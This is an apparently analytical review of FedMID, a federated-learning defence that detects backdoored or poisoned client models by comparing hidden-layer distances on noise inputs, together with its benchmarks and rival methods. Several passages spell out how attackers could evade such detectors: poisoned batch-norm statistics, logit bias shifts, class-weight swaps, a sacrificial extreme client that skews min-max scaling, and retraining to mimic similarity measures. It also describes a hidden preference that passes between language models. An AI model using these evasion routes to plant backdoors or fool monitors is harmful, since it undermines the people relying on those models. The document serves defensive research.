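A channel that detects a backdoor trigger would respond to something rare. Suppose such a channel has a value of 10 on 1% of photographs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so after standardising it gives about 9.9 on the rare photographs and −0.1 on all others. If its values on noise follow a bell curve, the standardised values will hardly ever exceed 4, and the next layer will never receive the strong signal it would react to.

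Correlations between channels can also differ between noise and photographs. If two standardised channels always rise and fall together on photographs, their sum has a standard deviation of 2, compared with only 1.41 if they are uncorrelated on noise. A later batch normalisation layer can rescale the sum but cannot restore the correlation. Mismatches like these may explain part of the gap between noise and real data in the distillation results, which was about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on Food101.

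More worryingly, the stored statistics have no effect on the comparison. Two models that differ only in these statistics give the same hidden outputs in training mode but can behave very differently in normal use. This matters if the server averages the stored statistics along with the weights, as simple implementations of FedAvg do.

Suppose two of ten clients submit honestly trained weights but report a mean of 5 for the example channel, while the other eight report 0.5. The average is 1.4. If the standard deviation stays at 0.2, the channel's standardised mean on real data in the global model will be (0.5 − 1.4)/0.2 = −4.5, and with γ = 1 and β = 0 the relu will set almost all of the channel's values to zero. Doing this to many channels could ruin the model, and the noise comparison would not flag the two clients.

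A server can guard against this quite easily, for instance by taking the median of the stored statistics, which would be 0.5 here. But this requires a separate check, and Han and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

They also did not run FedMID with the stored statistics, so it is unknown how much the switch helps to detect attackers. It may matter less than in distillation, where a student has to learn what the teacher does with photographs. The server only has to tell poisoned models from honest ones, which may still be possible if noise distorts all the models in much the same way. FedNIA's results give this some support. In two of its three sets of experiments, Hallaji and colleagues used a plain network with three hidden layers and list no batch normalisation for it, yet the defence still did better overall than the others they tested.

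### How many noise inputs are enough

Han and colleagues tested FedMID on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of noise images:

| Noise images | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Attack success rate, backdoor | Accuracy, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.4% | 11.9% | 75.5% |
| 200 | 73.7% | 12.2% | 74.2% |
| 500 | 74.8% | 11.8% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 11.6% | 74.3% |

The differences are smaller than the ordinary variation over the last ten rounds of training, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points for accuracy and just under 2 for attack success. Using 1,000 images instead of 100 therefore had no visible benefit. Han and colleagues conclude that FedMID also works with fewer than 100, but 100 was the smallest number they tried.

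A hundred images are enough to estimate the batch statistics because, in a convolutional layer, each channel's mean covers all positions in all images. Even where each image has shrunk to a 4 × 4 grid, each mean uses 1,600 values. FedMID also compares distances between pairs of probes, and 100 images form 4,950 pairs.

These attacks were not subtle, however. The backdoor attackers poisoned at least half of their training data, and the untargeted attackers flipped at least 80% of their labels. A server might need more probes to detect a subtler attack, and more probes will not help if the attack doesn't change any of the model's responses to noise. The type of noise could also matter. Hallaji and colleagues expect it to make little difference because their method relies on relative changes, but they tested only Gaussian noise.

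### Transformers and text

The switch requires batch normalisation, and Raikwar and Mishra state that their method will not work without it. Many current networks, including vision transformers, use layer normalisation instead. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) explains that layer normalisation normalises each input separately and stores no running statistics.

A transformer therefore has no stored statistics that could clash with the noise, which removes the worst part of the problem. However, it also has no setting that would bring each channel to its usual mean and variance. Layer normalisation fixes the overall scale of an input's features, but a particular feature may still take values on noise that it never takes on photographs. An alternative is to generate more realistic inputs, as Dou and colleagues do, although the common technique of fitting synthetic images to a network's stored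 batch statistics cannot be used here because a transformer has none.

Hallaji and colleagues say their approach could in principle extend to transformers, but neither they nor Han and colleagues tested one. The *FedMID* experiments used only ResNets with batch normalisation.

Both groups also tested only image classifiers. Text is harder to replace with Gaussian noise because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, while Gaussian noise consists of continuous values that don't correspond to tokens. The server could feed random tokens to the models. It could also replace the vectors that represent tokens inside the model with Gaussian noise, but then it would miss an attacker who had changed only the vector for a trigger word.

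Random tokens also look promising in another experiment by Li and colleagues, on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave a teacher model a hidden preference for cats and had it respond to prompts unrelated to animals. They then trained student models on the responses and asked them for their favourite animal. Students chose cats 91% of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63% when they were gibberish and 34% when they were medical questions, compared with 3% for a model without the preference. Responses to meaningless text thus passed on the preference more often than responses to meaningful text from an unrelated field. However, this preference was always active, unlike a backdoor, and the students were trained on many responses, whereas the detection method compares only a few.

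## How FedMID compares hidden layers and scores clients

After running the same noise images through every client's model, the server must turn each client's large set of hidden outputs into a single weight. FedMID's method comes from knowledge distillation, where researchers also need to measure how closely one network matches another.

### Three ways to match a teacher

A student network can learn to match a teacher's predictions, its hidden outputs, or the relations between its outputs for different inputs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, give a formula for each. Let tᵢ and sᵢ be the vectors that the teacher and the student compute for input *i*. To match predictions, training reduces

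$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(t_i/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_i/\tau)\big)$$

The vectors here are logits, the class scores from the last layer. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher temperature τ evens out the probabilities, so unlikely classes count for more.

Training matches the student's hidden outputs to the teacher's by reducing the squared distance ‖tᵢ − β(sᵢ)‖², where tᵢ is the teacher's output and sᵢ is the student's. The student's layer is usually smaller, so a learned linear map β converts its output to the teacher's size.

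Relational distillation works with pairs of inputs. For each pair it computes

$$\psi(t_i,t_j)=\frac{\|t_i-t_j\|}{\mu}$$

where μ is the average distance between pairs in the batch, and it penalises the student when its value differs from the teacher's. The student may give any single input a completely different vector from the teacher's, as long as the distances between inputs agree.

Park and colleagues tested this on image retrieval with photographs of cars, counting how often a photograph's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category. A small student scored 68.8% with ordinary training, 73.1% when it first learned to match the teacher's hidden outputs, and 81.7% when it learned only from distances. The teacher scored 77.2%. Retrieval favours this method because it depends on distances, but the result shows that distances between inputs can hold much of what a network has learned.

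Han and colleagues chose to compare relations because hidden units can change order during training. Comparing predictions would also avoid this problem, but it would cover only the last layer. Since honest clients in FedAvg seldom reorder many units, comparing hidden outputs directly might also work, and it would detect some changes that distances miss. Han and colleagues did not test whether direct comparison works better than relations.

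### The algorithm

Suppose the server has M probes, and let z_k be the hidden output of client *i*'s model at layer *l* for probe *k*. The server first computes the distance between every pair of probes:

$$S_i^{(l)}[k,m]=\big\|z_k^{(l)}-z_m^{(l)}\big\|$$

This gives each client one M × M matrix per layer. To compare clients *i* and *j*, the server averages the absolute differences between their matrices:

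$$\mathrm{Dist}^{(l)}(i,j)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big|S_i^{(l)}[k,m]-S_j^{(l)}[k,m]\Big|$$

The anomaly score of client *i* at layer *l* is its median distance to the other clients in the round:

$$\mathrm{Anom}^{(l)}(i)=\operatorname*{median}_{j\neq i}\ \mathrm{Dist}^{(l)}(i,j)$$

Layers can have very different scales, so the server rescales the anomaly scores within each layer, giving 0 to the lowest client and 1 to the highest. This is min-max scaling. It then averages over the set of layers 𝓛 and reverses the sign, so that a higher score means a more normal client:

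$$N(i)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\frac{\mathrm{Anom}^{(l)}(i)-\min_j \mathrm{Anom}^{(l)}(j)}{\max_j \mathrm{Anom}^{(l)}(j)-\min_j \mathrm{Anom}^{(l)}(j)}$$

The set includes the logits, which Han and colleagues added to catch attackers who alter only the last layer.

A second min-max scaling turns N(i) into a number sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the server converts this into a weight:

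$$a_i=\mathrm{clamp}_{0\sim1}\left(\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}+0.5\right)$$

The logarithm is the log-odds of sᵢ, and the clamp replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Two fixed rules then override the formula. The half of the clients with the highest weights, rounded up, get a weight of 1, and the client with the lowest weight gets 0. Finally, the server updates the global model:

$$\phi^{t+1}=\phi^t+\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i a_i\,\Delta_i^t$$

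where n₊ is the number of clients with a positive weight. Unlike FedAvg, this formula ignores how many training examples each client has, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming a large dataset.

The paper defines the median inconsistently. Its pseudocode leaves out a client's distance to itself, as above, while its formula includes that distance, which is zero. With ten clients, the median is the fifth-smallest distance to the others under the pseudocode and the average of the fourth- and fifth-smallest under the formula, so the choice should rarely matter.

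### An example with three probes

This example uses four new clients, a single layer with two units, and three probes. Client A's hidden outputs are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). Client B's are the same with the two units swapped: (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0). Client C's are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Client D is an honest client with slightly different data, and its hidden outputs for the three probes are 3.1, 4 and 5.1 apart.

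| Client | Distances between probes | Dist to A | Dist to B | Dist to C | Dist to D | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | – | 0 | 1.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | – | 1.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.91 | – | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| D | 3.1, 4, 5.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.95 | – | 0.04 |

For A and C, the three distances differ by 2, 3 and 3.59, which add up to 8.59. Each pair of probes appears twice in the nine-entry matrix, so the result is 2 × 8.59/9 ≈ 1.91.

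C has by far the highest median. Min-max scaling gives it an anomaly score of 1 and the others 0, so C gets no weight and A, B and D each contribute a third of the update.

A unit-by-unit comparison would have picked out B instead, since its outputs are 3.3 from A's on average and C's are only 1.7 away.

### What the distances leave out

The matrix is the same for A and B because reordering units does not change distances. Nor does rotating the hidden outputs or shifting them all by the same amount. To see this, replace every hidden output *z*, written as a row, with zQ + b, where *b* is a fixed vector and Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity:

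$$\big\|(z_kQ+b)-(z_mQ+b)\big\|^2=(z_k-z_m)\,QQ^{\top}(z_k-z_m)^{\top}=\|z_k-z_m\|^2$$

The proof covers permutations, rotations and reflections because they are all orthogonal. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) explains the converse, that any two sets of points with the same distances differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection. The matrix therefore leaves out only these differences.

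This usually does little harm in a hidden layer, because shifting its outputs changes the next layer's inputs, and the relu there will normally change the distances. But no layer follows the logits, so an attacker could train honestly and then add 1,000 to the last layer's bias for "bird". This raises the bird score by 1,000 on every input, which makes the attacker's model label everything as a bird without changing any of its distance matrices. FedMID would score this client as if it were honest. Even averaged across ten clients, the shift would add 100 to the global model's bird score, probably enough to make it call every image a bird.

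An attacker could also swap the last layer's weights for the "cat" and "dog" classes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, points out that a measure that ignores the order of units cannot distinguish two models that assign full probability to different classes. Ignoring order makes sense for hidden units, whose order is arbitrary, but not for outputs. Park and colleagues likewise advise against using relations alone for a softmax layer, where the individual values matter. Han and colleagues did not test either attack, and both undermine their reason for including the logits.

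The server could fix this cheaply by comparing the logits directly, class by class, and keeping the distance matrices for the hidden layers.

### Differences in scale

Distances change when hidden outputs grow or shrink, which can cause a false alarm. Client C's outputs are A's with the first unit divided by 3 and the second by 4. If C's next layer multiplied them by 3 and 4, C would compute the same function as A, but FedMID would still exclude C if it compared only this layer. Such large rescalings are unlikely within one round when clients start from the same model, so this problem is less serious than the attack on the logits.

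A measure that ignored the scale of each unit would be worse. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that a measure that ignores both rotations and the scale of individual units must ignore every invertible linear transformation. It also proves that such a measure will generally give the same result for any two networks if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. The measure would therefore be useless for comparing ResNet-18's last hidden layer, which has 512 units, when FedMID uses as few as 100 probes.

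Relational distillation divides distances by their average, μ, which removes only the overall scale. FedMID omits this step. In the example, dividing by μ would reduce the difference between A and C from 1.91 to 0.06 and the difference between A and D from 0.04 to 0.007, so C would still stand out, but much less.

Keeping the scale probably makes sense when the probes are noise, because random images are all nearly the same distance apart. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each comes from the standard normal distribution, the distance between two images is about 78, with a standard deviation of only 1. Early layers combine small patches from all over the image and are likely to preserve much of this evenness. If the off-diagonal entries in a matrix are all about the same, most of its information is in their overall scale, which dividing by the average would remove.

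### The median and the honest majority

Using the median distance protects the server against attackers whose models resemble one another. Suppose four of the ten clients in a round are attackers with identical models. Each honest client is at distance 1 from every other honest client and 2 from every attacker. An honest client's average distance to the others is (5 × 1 + 4 × 2)/9 ≈ 1.44, while an attacker's is (3 × 0 + 6 × 2)/9 ≈ 1.33, so averaging would make the attackers look slightly more normal. The median distance is 1 for an honest client and 2 for an attacker.

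This works only while honest clients are in the majority. With five attackers, both groups would have a median of 2. With six, the attackers would have a median of 0 and the honest clients would still have 2, so the server would keep the attackers.

### How scaling affects the scores

Min-max scaling depends on the most extreme client, so an attacker who controls two clients can use one to get the other accepted. Suppose honest clients have an anomaly score of 1 in every layer and a malicious client has 5. On its own, the malicious client is the most anomalous and gets no weight. If the attacker adds a second client with a wrecked model that scores 100, the second client gets no weight, but the first client's scaled anomaly falls to (5 − 1)/(100 − 1) ≈ 0.04, so its *s* is 0.96 and it gets full weight.

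None of the attacks that Han and colleagues tested does this. The server could guard against it by measuring each client's distance from the median relative to the typical spread, as FedMAST does. A single extreme client barely affects the median or the typical spread.

Scaling each layer separately also gives every layer the same influence, even layers where the clients hardly differ. For example, an attacker who changes only the last of 20 layers might score 0.3 in each of the other 19, like a typical honest client, and 1 in the last, where honest clients score about 0. The attacker then averages 0.335 and the typical honest client 0.285. An honest client with somewhat unusual data that scores 0.4 in each of the first 19 layers averages 0.38, so it looks more suspicious than the attacker.

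### From scores to weights

The log-odds formula comes from FoolsGold, a defence introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) against sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker. FoolsGold measures the angle between clients' accumulated updates and treats high similarity as suspicious, because sybils share a goal while honest clients have different data. FedMID instead treats low similarity as suspicious, although Han and colleagues cite FoolsGold's finding that attackers resemble one another as their reason for using the median.

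FoolsGold first gives each client a weight of one minus its highest similarity to any other client. But even very similar sybils are not identical, so each keeps a little weight. In one test with 990 sybils and 10 honest clients, a weight of just 0.01 per sybil would have given the sybils almost as much total influence as the honest clients at full weight. The log-odds formula pushes such small weights to 0 and high ones to 1.

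FedMID's formula gives no weight to clients with *s* below 0.38, full weight to those above 0.62, and partial weight to those in between. This is close to a simple cut-off, but *s* only measures clients relative to each other. The most anomalous client has an *s* of 0 however much or little it differs from the others. The rule that the lowest client gets no weight is redundant, because the formula already gives no weight to a client with an *s* of 0.

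In every round without an attacker, at least one honest client gets zero weight, and often several do. Suppose ten honest clients have values of *s* spread evenly from 0 to 1. The formula gives full weight to four of them, partial weights of 0.72 and 0.28 to two, and zero to the other four. The rule about the top half raises the 0.72 to 1, so the server would use five clients at full weight and one at 0.28. Because the server divides by the number of clients with positive weights, which is six, instead of the sum of the weights, it would also take a step 12% smaller than a proper weighted average.

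The top-half rule matters most when one client looks much more normal than the rest, since without it the server might use only that client. Han and colleagues say their fixed rules make training more stable in rounds without attackers. In their main experiments, 4 of 20 clients were malicious and the server drew 10 per round, so a round had only about a 4% chance of having no attackers.

In the one test without attackers, FedMID reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FedAvg reached 75.1%, a difference well within the variation between rounds. Excluding honest clients therefore had little effect on overall accuracy, but this does not show how well the model worked for those clients.

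### Centred kernel alignment

Neuroscientists already used the kind of distance matrix found in FedMID, which they call a representational dissimilarity matrix (*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, 2023). They use it to compare, for instance, how two brain areas respond to the same pictures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a more common choice in machine learning, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

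Let X and Y hold two networks' hidden outputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The usual version of CKA, from Kornblith and colleagues, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the squared norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. The same formula gives the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between inputs. CKA therefore also compares relations between inputs, and it runs from 0 to 1. The two methods are close relatives. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that a version of CKA without the division is proportional to the distance between two networks' matrices of squared distances, once these are centred.

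Like FedMID's measure, CKA ignores reordering, rotation and shifts, but it also ignores overall scale. In the three-probe example, CKA is 0.98 between A and C and 0.9996 between A and D. The value for A and C is high because C is almost a shrunken copy of A.

CKA also responds differently to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound in which CKA's shortfall from 1 grows with the square of the change in hidden outputs. FedMID's distance grows roughly in proportion to the change. Squaring the distances would change the clients' weights but not their order. Under FedMID's measure, a client with half the worst client's distance would have an *s* of about 0.5 and a weight of 0.5. With squared distances, its *s* would be about 0.75, and it would get full weight.

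Kornblith and colleagues give a reason to trust distances between inputs. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar main directions of variation, and these directions largely determine the distances, so the distances are similar too. For the same reason, changes in minor directions barely affect the distances. If two probes are 10 apart and an attacker moves them apart by 1 in a perpendicular direction, the distance rises only to about 10.05. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which CKA hardly changed when researchers removed minor directions, even though a classifier using the remaining ones became much less accurate. Both distances and CKA could therefore miss a backdoor that uses a minor direction.

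Davari and colleagues found that CKA can also be low for networks that work equally well. They took a network's hidden outputs for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and shifted the outputs for one class in a direction that left the classes just as easy to separate. CKA between the original and shifted outputs fell towards zero, although one linear classifier could classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the output for a single image far enough also made CKA drop sharply.

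FedMID's measure is steadier in the second case. Moving one of 100 probes by a distance *c* changes its distance to each other probe by at most *c*, so the average changes by at most about *c*/50. But moving a whole group of probes would affect FedMID's measure too and might make an honest client look malicious.

CKA can be high for networks that have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had high CKA values, although their filters looked nothing alike. If noise probes give similar results, early layers may separate clients poorly, yet FedMID gives them the same weight as late layers.

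Extra units can also distort comparisons of hidden layers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks with the same function if one contains many duplicates of some units, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that units carrying irrelevant noise can also lower it. Clients in federated learning all have the same number of units, so duplication matters less for FedMID, but its distances still include units that the next layer ignores.

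Unlike CKA, FedMID's measure obeys the triangle inequality. If clients A and B are 0.1 apart, and B and C are 0.2 apart, then A and C are at most 0.3 apart. Being close to one honest client therefore limits how far a client can be from the others, which makes medians over clients easier to interpret. Han and colleagues did not test FedMID with CKA, so it is unclear which measure would detect more attackers.

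An attacker could manipulate both measures. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to change the CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also arranged the values into pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree. An attacker could use the same kind of training to bring a poisoned model's distance matrices closer to those of the global model.

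## How FedMID performed in its authors' tests

Han and colleagues tested FedMID in 2024 on four datasets of small images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), SVHN (10 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They divided each dataset among 20 clients with β = 0.5 and made four of the clients attackers throughout training. In each of 100 rounds, the server drew ten clients, each of which trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch.

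There were only four attackers in total, so at most four of the ten clients in any round could be malicious. Honest clients were therefore always in the majority, and these tests did not cover the case where FedMID's median fails.

The backdoor attackers put their trigger in the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as the target class. The untargeted attackers gave their training images random labels.

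### The parameter methods it competed against

Han and colleagues compared FedMID with plain FedAvg and ten defences that work on parameters, including the coordinate-wise median, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. Of the others, trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates, and Bucket averages the updates in small groups before applying RFA. ResidualBase and DnC look for outliers in other ways. Multi-Krum and DnC were given the number of attackers to expect, and FLTrust was given 100 images from the training set, while FedMID had neither.

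The most serious competitor is FedCPA, from Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*. Three of FedMID's four authors also worked on it. FedCPA gives each parameter *n* of client *i* an importance:

$$p_i[n]=\big|\Delta_i[n]\cdot\theta_i[n]\big|$$

A parameter is important if it is large and changed a lot during the round. The server lists each client's most important 1% of parameters and its least important 1%, about 110,000 each for ResNet-18. It then compares two clients by how much their lists overlap and how similarly they rank the parameters they share. A client's score is its average similarity to the round's clients plus its similarity to an earlier global model. The server turns scores into weights with the same log-odds formula as FedMID.

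The idea came from an experiment in which a round of honest training mostly reordered parameters of medium importance, while poisoned training disturbed the top and bottom of the ranking more. The method is sensitive to the length of the lists. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 12.5% with lists of 1%, but 63.4% with 0.5% and 51.6% with 5%. FedMID's nearest equivalent setting is the number of probes, which hardly affected its results.

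### Results against backdoors

These are the attack success rates for some of the methods, averaged over the last ten rounds:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 50.9% | 48.1% | 22.0% | 96.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 40.4% | 0.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| RFA | 44.8% | 0.7% | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| FedCPA | 18.5% | 0.6% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| FedMID | 11.8% | 0.6% | 20.9% | 0.6% |

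Even with a perfect defence, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 would be about 10%, evidently because the test includes triggered images that already belong to the target class, which a model without the backdoor would also assign to that class. In one of the later tests, FedMID's global model was 88.7% accurate and had an attack success rate of 10.4%. Ordinary mistakes spread over nine wrong classes would account for only about one percentage point of that rate. FedMID's 11.8% is therefore close to complete protection, while a modest part of the backdoor's effect remained under FedCPA.

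The leading methods differed much less on the other datasets. On SVHN, attack success was only one percentage point higher with no defence than with FedMID, so the backdoor hardly worked to begin with. Attack success there probably can't fall much below 20%, because the most common digit makes up about a fifth of the test images. On CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum, RFA and FedCPA also stopped the attack.

On TinyImageNet, FedCPA was arguably a better choice than FedMID. It blocked the backdoor about as well and was more accurate (38.1% against 36.1%). FedMID ranked tenth of the twelve methods in accuracy, though most of those ranked above it failed to block the backdoor.

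FedMID combined low attack success with high accuracy on all four datasets more reliably than any of the parameter methods. FedCPA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 39.8%, compared with FedMID's 48.2%, and Multi-Krum failed on CIFAR-10.

### Results against untargeted attacks

Against attackers who used random labels, FedMID ranked second or third on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 75.1% without attackers to 67.8% with them. FedCPA restored it to 74.9% and FedMID to 74.8%. Bucket beat FedMID by 48.5% to 48.1% on CIFAR-100 and by about one percentage point on TinyImageNet.

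The omniscient attackers in these tests used an attack called LIE. They take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates, parameter by parameter, and send

$$\Delta_a=\mu+z\sigma$$

where *z* sets how far the poisoned update strays. The results appear to cover CIFAR-10 only. FLTrust had the highest accuracy under the untargeted version, 72.3%, followed by FedAvg with 71.6% and FedMID with 71.4%. Since staying close to the honest updates limits the damage, there was little to gain from removing an attacker and something to lose from removing an honest client by mistake. Several defences made matters worse: accuracy was 64.0% with FedCPA, 59.4% with RFA and 54.5% with DnC.

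FedMID did better against the backdoor version of LIE. Adding a multiple of σ would not by itself plant a backdoor, so the attackers presumably train one and then confine it to the permitted range. The attack succeeded 11.9% of the time under FedMID, compared with 23.2% under Multi-Krum, 23.6% under FedCPA and 52.0% under FedAvg. One would hope for this result from a method that compares outputs, since LIE hides the attack in the natural spread of the parameters.

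### Changing the conditions

Han and colleagues then repeated the simple backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, changing one condition at a time. The attack success rates include these:

| Condition | FedAvg | FedCPA | FedMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50.9% | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| β = 0.25 (more uneven data) | 56.9% | 32.4% | 22.0% |
| β = 5 (more even data) | 61.6% | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 local epochs | 42.9% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
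| ResNet-101 | 51.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% attackers | 31.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 25% attackers | 49.9% | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| 10 clients | 64.1% | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| 30 clients | 52.1% | 25.1% | 29.3% |

FedMID's lead over FedCPA is largest when the data are most uneven, but that is also when backdoor attacks succeed most often against FedMID. At β = 0.25, the attack success rate against FedMID is nearly double the rate at the default β. When β is 2 or more, the two methods perform almost equally.

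The results for longer local training weaken one argument for FedMID, which is that parameter-based methods should get worse as clients train for longer and their parameters drift apart. Multi-Krum did get slightly worse, with attack success rising from 40.4% at one epoch to 45.2% at ten. But FedCPA improved until it was within a fraction of a point of FedMID. Using the parameters more cleverly apparently avoids much of the problem.

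The difference in attack success between FedMID and FedCPA also disappeared with larger networks, but FedMID remained more accurate. With ResNet-50, both methods kept attack success below 12%, while accuracy was 85.9% for FedMID and 80.4% for FedCPA. Replacing FedAvg with FedProx, a variant designed for clients with differing data, changed little. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 12.0% for FedMID and 18.8% for FedCPA.

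The most worrying result came with 30 clients, when the attack success rate against FedMID rose to 29.3%, higher than against FedCPA. It also varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Han and colleagues do not discuss this result. Attackers could not have been a majority in any round, because there were only six of them and the server drew 15 clients each time. But each client had less data, and the global model was only 60% accurate after 100 rounds, so perhaps the honest clients' models had not yet come to behave similarly.

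The FedMID tests also used at most 30 clients, and real systems can be far larger. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard conditions for testing backdoors because papers differ so much in their settings. It uses 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and between 3,550 and 660,120 for datasets already divided by user, with 10% of clients malicious. It is unclear how FedMID would perform with that many clients.

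### How reliable the numbers are

Han and colleagues summarise their main results by average rank. FedMID's is 2.0, and Multi-Krum is second with 4.9. Ranks don't reflect the size of differences, so FedMID's 0.04-point lead over Bucket against backdoors on SVHN counts as much as its lead of almost seven points on CIFAR-10. The single LIE experiment, where FedCPA did badly, also makes up half of the average. For the simpler attacks on all four datasets, FedCPA comes second, with an average rank of about 3.3 against FedMID's 2.3.

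The spreads in the results measure variation over the last ten rounds of training. Han and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random draws, and some results appear to be due to chance. A defence should not get much better and then much worse as attackers are added, but the attack success rate against trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 was 45% with 15% attackers, 19% with 20% attackers and 60% with 25% attackers.

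FedCPA's 18.5% may be partly due to chance as well. In the 2023 paper, Han and colleagues reported 12.5% for what seems to be the same test, and their backdoor figures for FedAvg and six other defences match those in the *FedMID* paper to within rounding. With the earlier number, FedMID's lead on CIFAR-10 would be 0.7 points instead of 6.7. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, FedCPA's figure was higher in 2023 (4.8%) than in 2024 (0.7%).

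The appendix to the *FedMID* paper also appears to contain copying errors. It gives ResidualBase an accuracy of 30.06 ± 32.87 at β = 1, the same figures it gives for that method's attack success rate at β = 5. RFA's accuracy with ResNet-101, 68.68 ± 17.86, is identical to its attack success rate in the same test. Han and colleagues cite these large spreads as evidence that the two methods are unstable. The errors don't affect FedMID's own figures, but that criticism of its competitors should probably be disregarded.

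### Light poisoning and missed detections

Han and colleagues list two poisoning levels for backdoor attacks, 50% and 80% of the attacker's images, but give only one set of results. Those results are for the 80% level, because the figures that match the 2023 paper match its results at 80%. That level is probably the easier one to defend against. In the 2023 paper, lowering the level from 80% to 50% raised the success rate of attacks against FedCPA from 12.5% to 21.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 4.8% to 43.2% on TinyImageNet.

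Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, found a similar pattern in a study of nine other backdoor defences. They varied the poisoned share from 10% to 50%, and several defences did better as it rose. FoolsGold, for example, failed completely at 20% when each client had images of only two classes, but stopped the attack at 40%. An attacker who accepts a weaker backdoor may therefore be much harder to catch than those FedMID was tested against.

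Ye and colleagues also measured how often each defence caught malicious clients and how often it accepted honest ones, which the main *FedMID* results do not report. Attack success and accuracy reflect these rates only indirectly. Ye and colleagues found that a defence generally needed to catch more than 95% of malicious clients to succeed.

FedMID was not among the nine defences that Ye and colleagues tested, and no independent retest seems to have appeared since 2024. The most similar defence they tested was CrowdGuard, which compares the hidden outputs of clients' models with those of the global model, using other clients' real data as inputs. On CIFAR-10, CrowdGuard failed whenever clients had different mixes of classes, even at the Dirichlet setting of 0.5 used by Han and colleagues, and attack success exceeded 90%. The conditions were harsher than in Han and colleagues' tests, with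 30% of clients malicious and only 20% of their data poisoned. FedMID might also have failed under these conditions, or its different scoring might have prevented that.

### Which part of FedMID does the work

Han and colleagues tested FedMID against ten rival defences, all of which compare parameters. They did not include DeepSight or FLARE, which compare outputs, although both date from 2022. The benchmarks therefore offer evidence that FedMID is a good defence, but little evidence on whether noise images and distance matrices are a good way to compare outputs.

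Han and colleagues varied only the number of noise images, so their tests cannot separate the effect of the probes from the effect of the distance measure. An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, could have done so. The researchers could have kept the distance matrices and used real photographs as probes, or kept the noise and compared hidden outputs directly.

Even FedCPA differs from FedMID in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. They share a weighting formula, but FedMID also gives full weight to the more normal half of the clients, which might explain some of its higher accuracy. With no attackers, FedMID's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about three points higher than FedCPA's. Adding the same rule to FedCPA would have been an easy way to check its effect.

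FedMID gives every layer equal influence, but it might work better with fewer layers, and this should be tested too. Ye and colleagues concluded that outputs from the final layer distinguish backdoored models better than outputs from all layers, because early layers detect generic features that honest and backdoored models share.

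## Comparing predictions, last hidden layers and active neurons

FedMID's server reads every layer of each client's model but keeps only the distances between probes. Other methods keep more detail about a single layer. DeepSight uses the class probabilities, FLARE uses the last hidden layer, and FedDebug lists the neurons that respond to an input. These choices affect which attacks each method can detect.

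### Predictions relative to the global model

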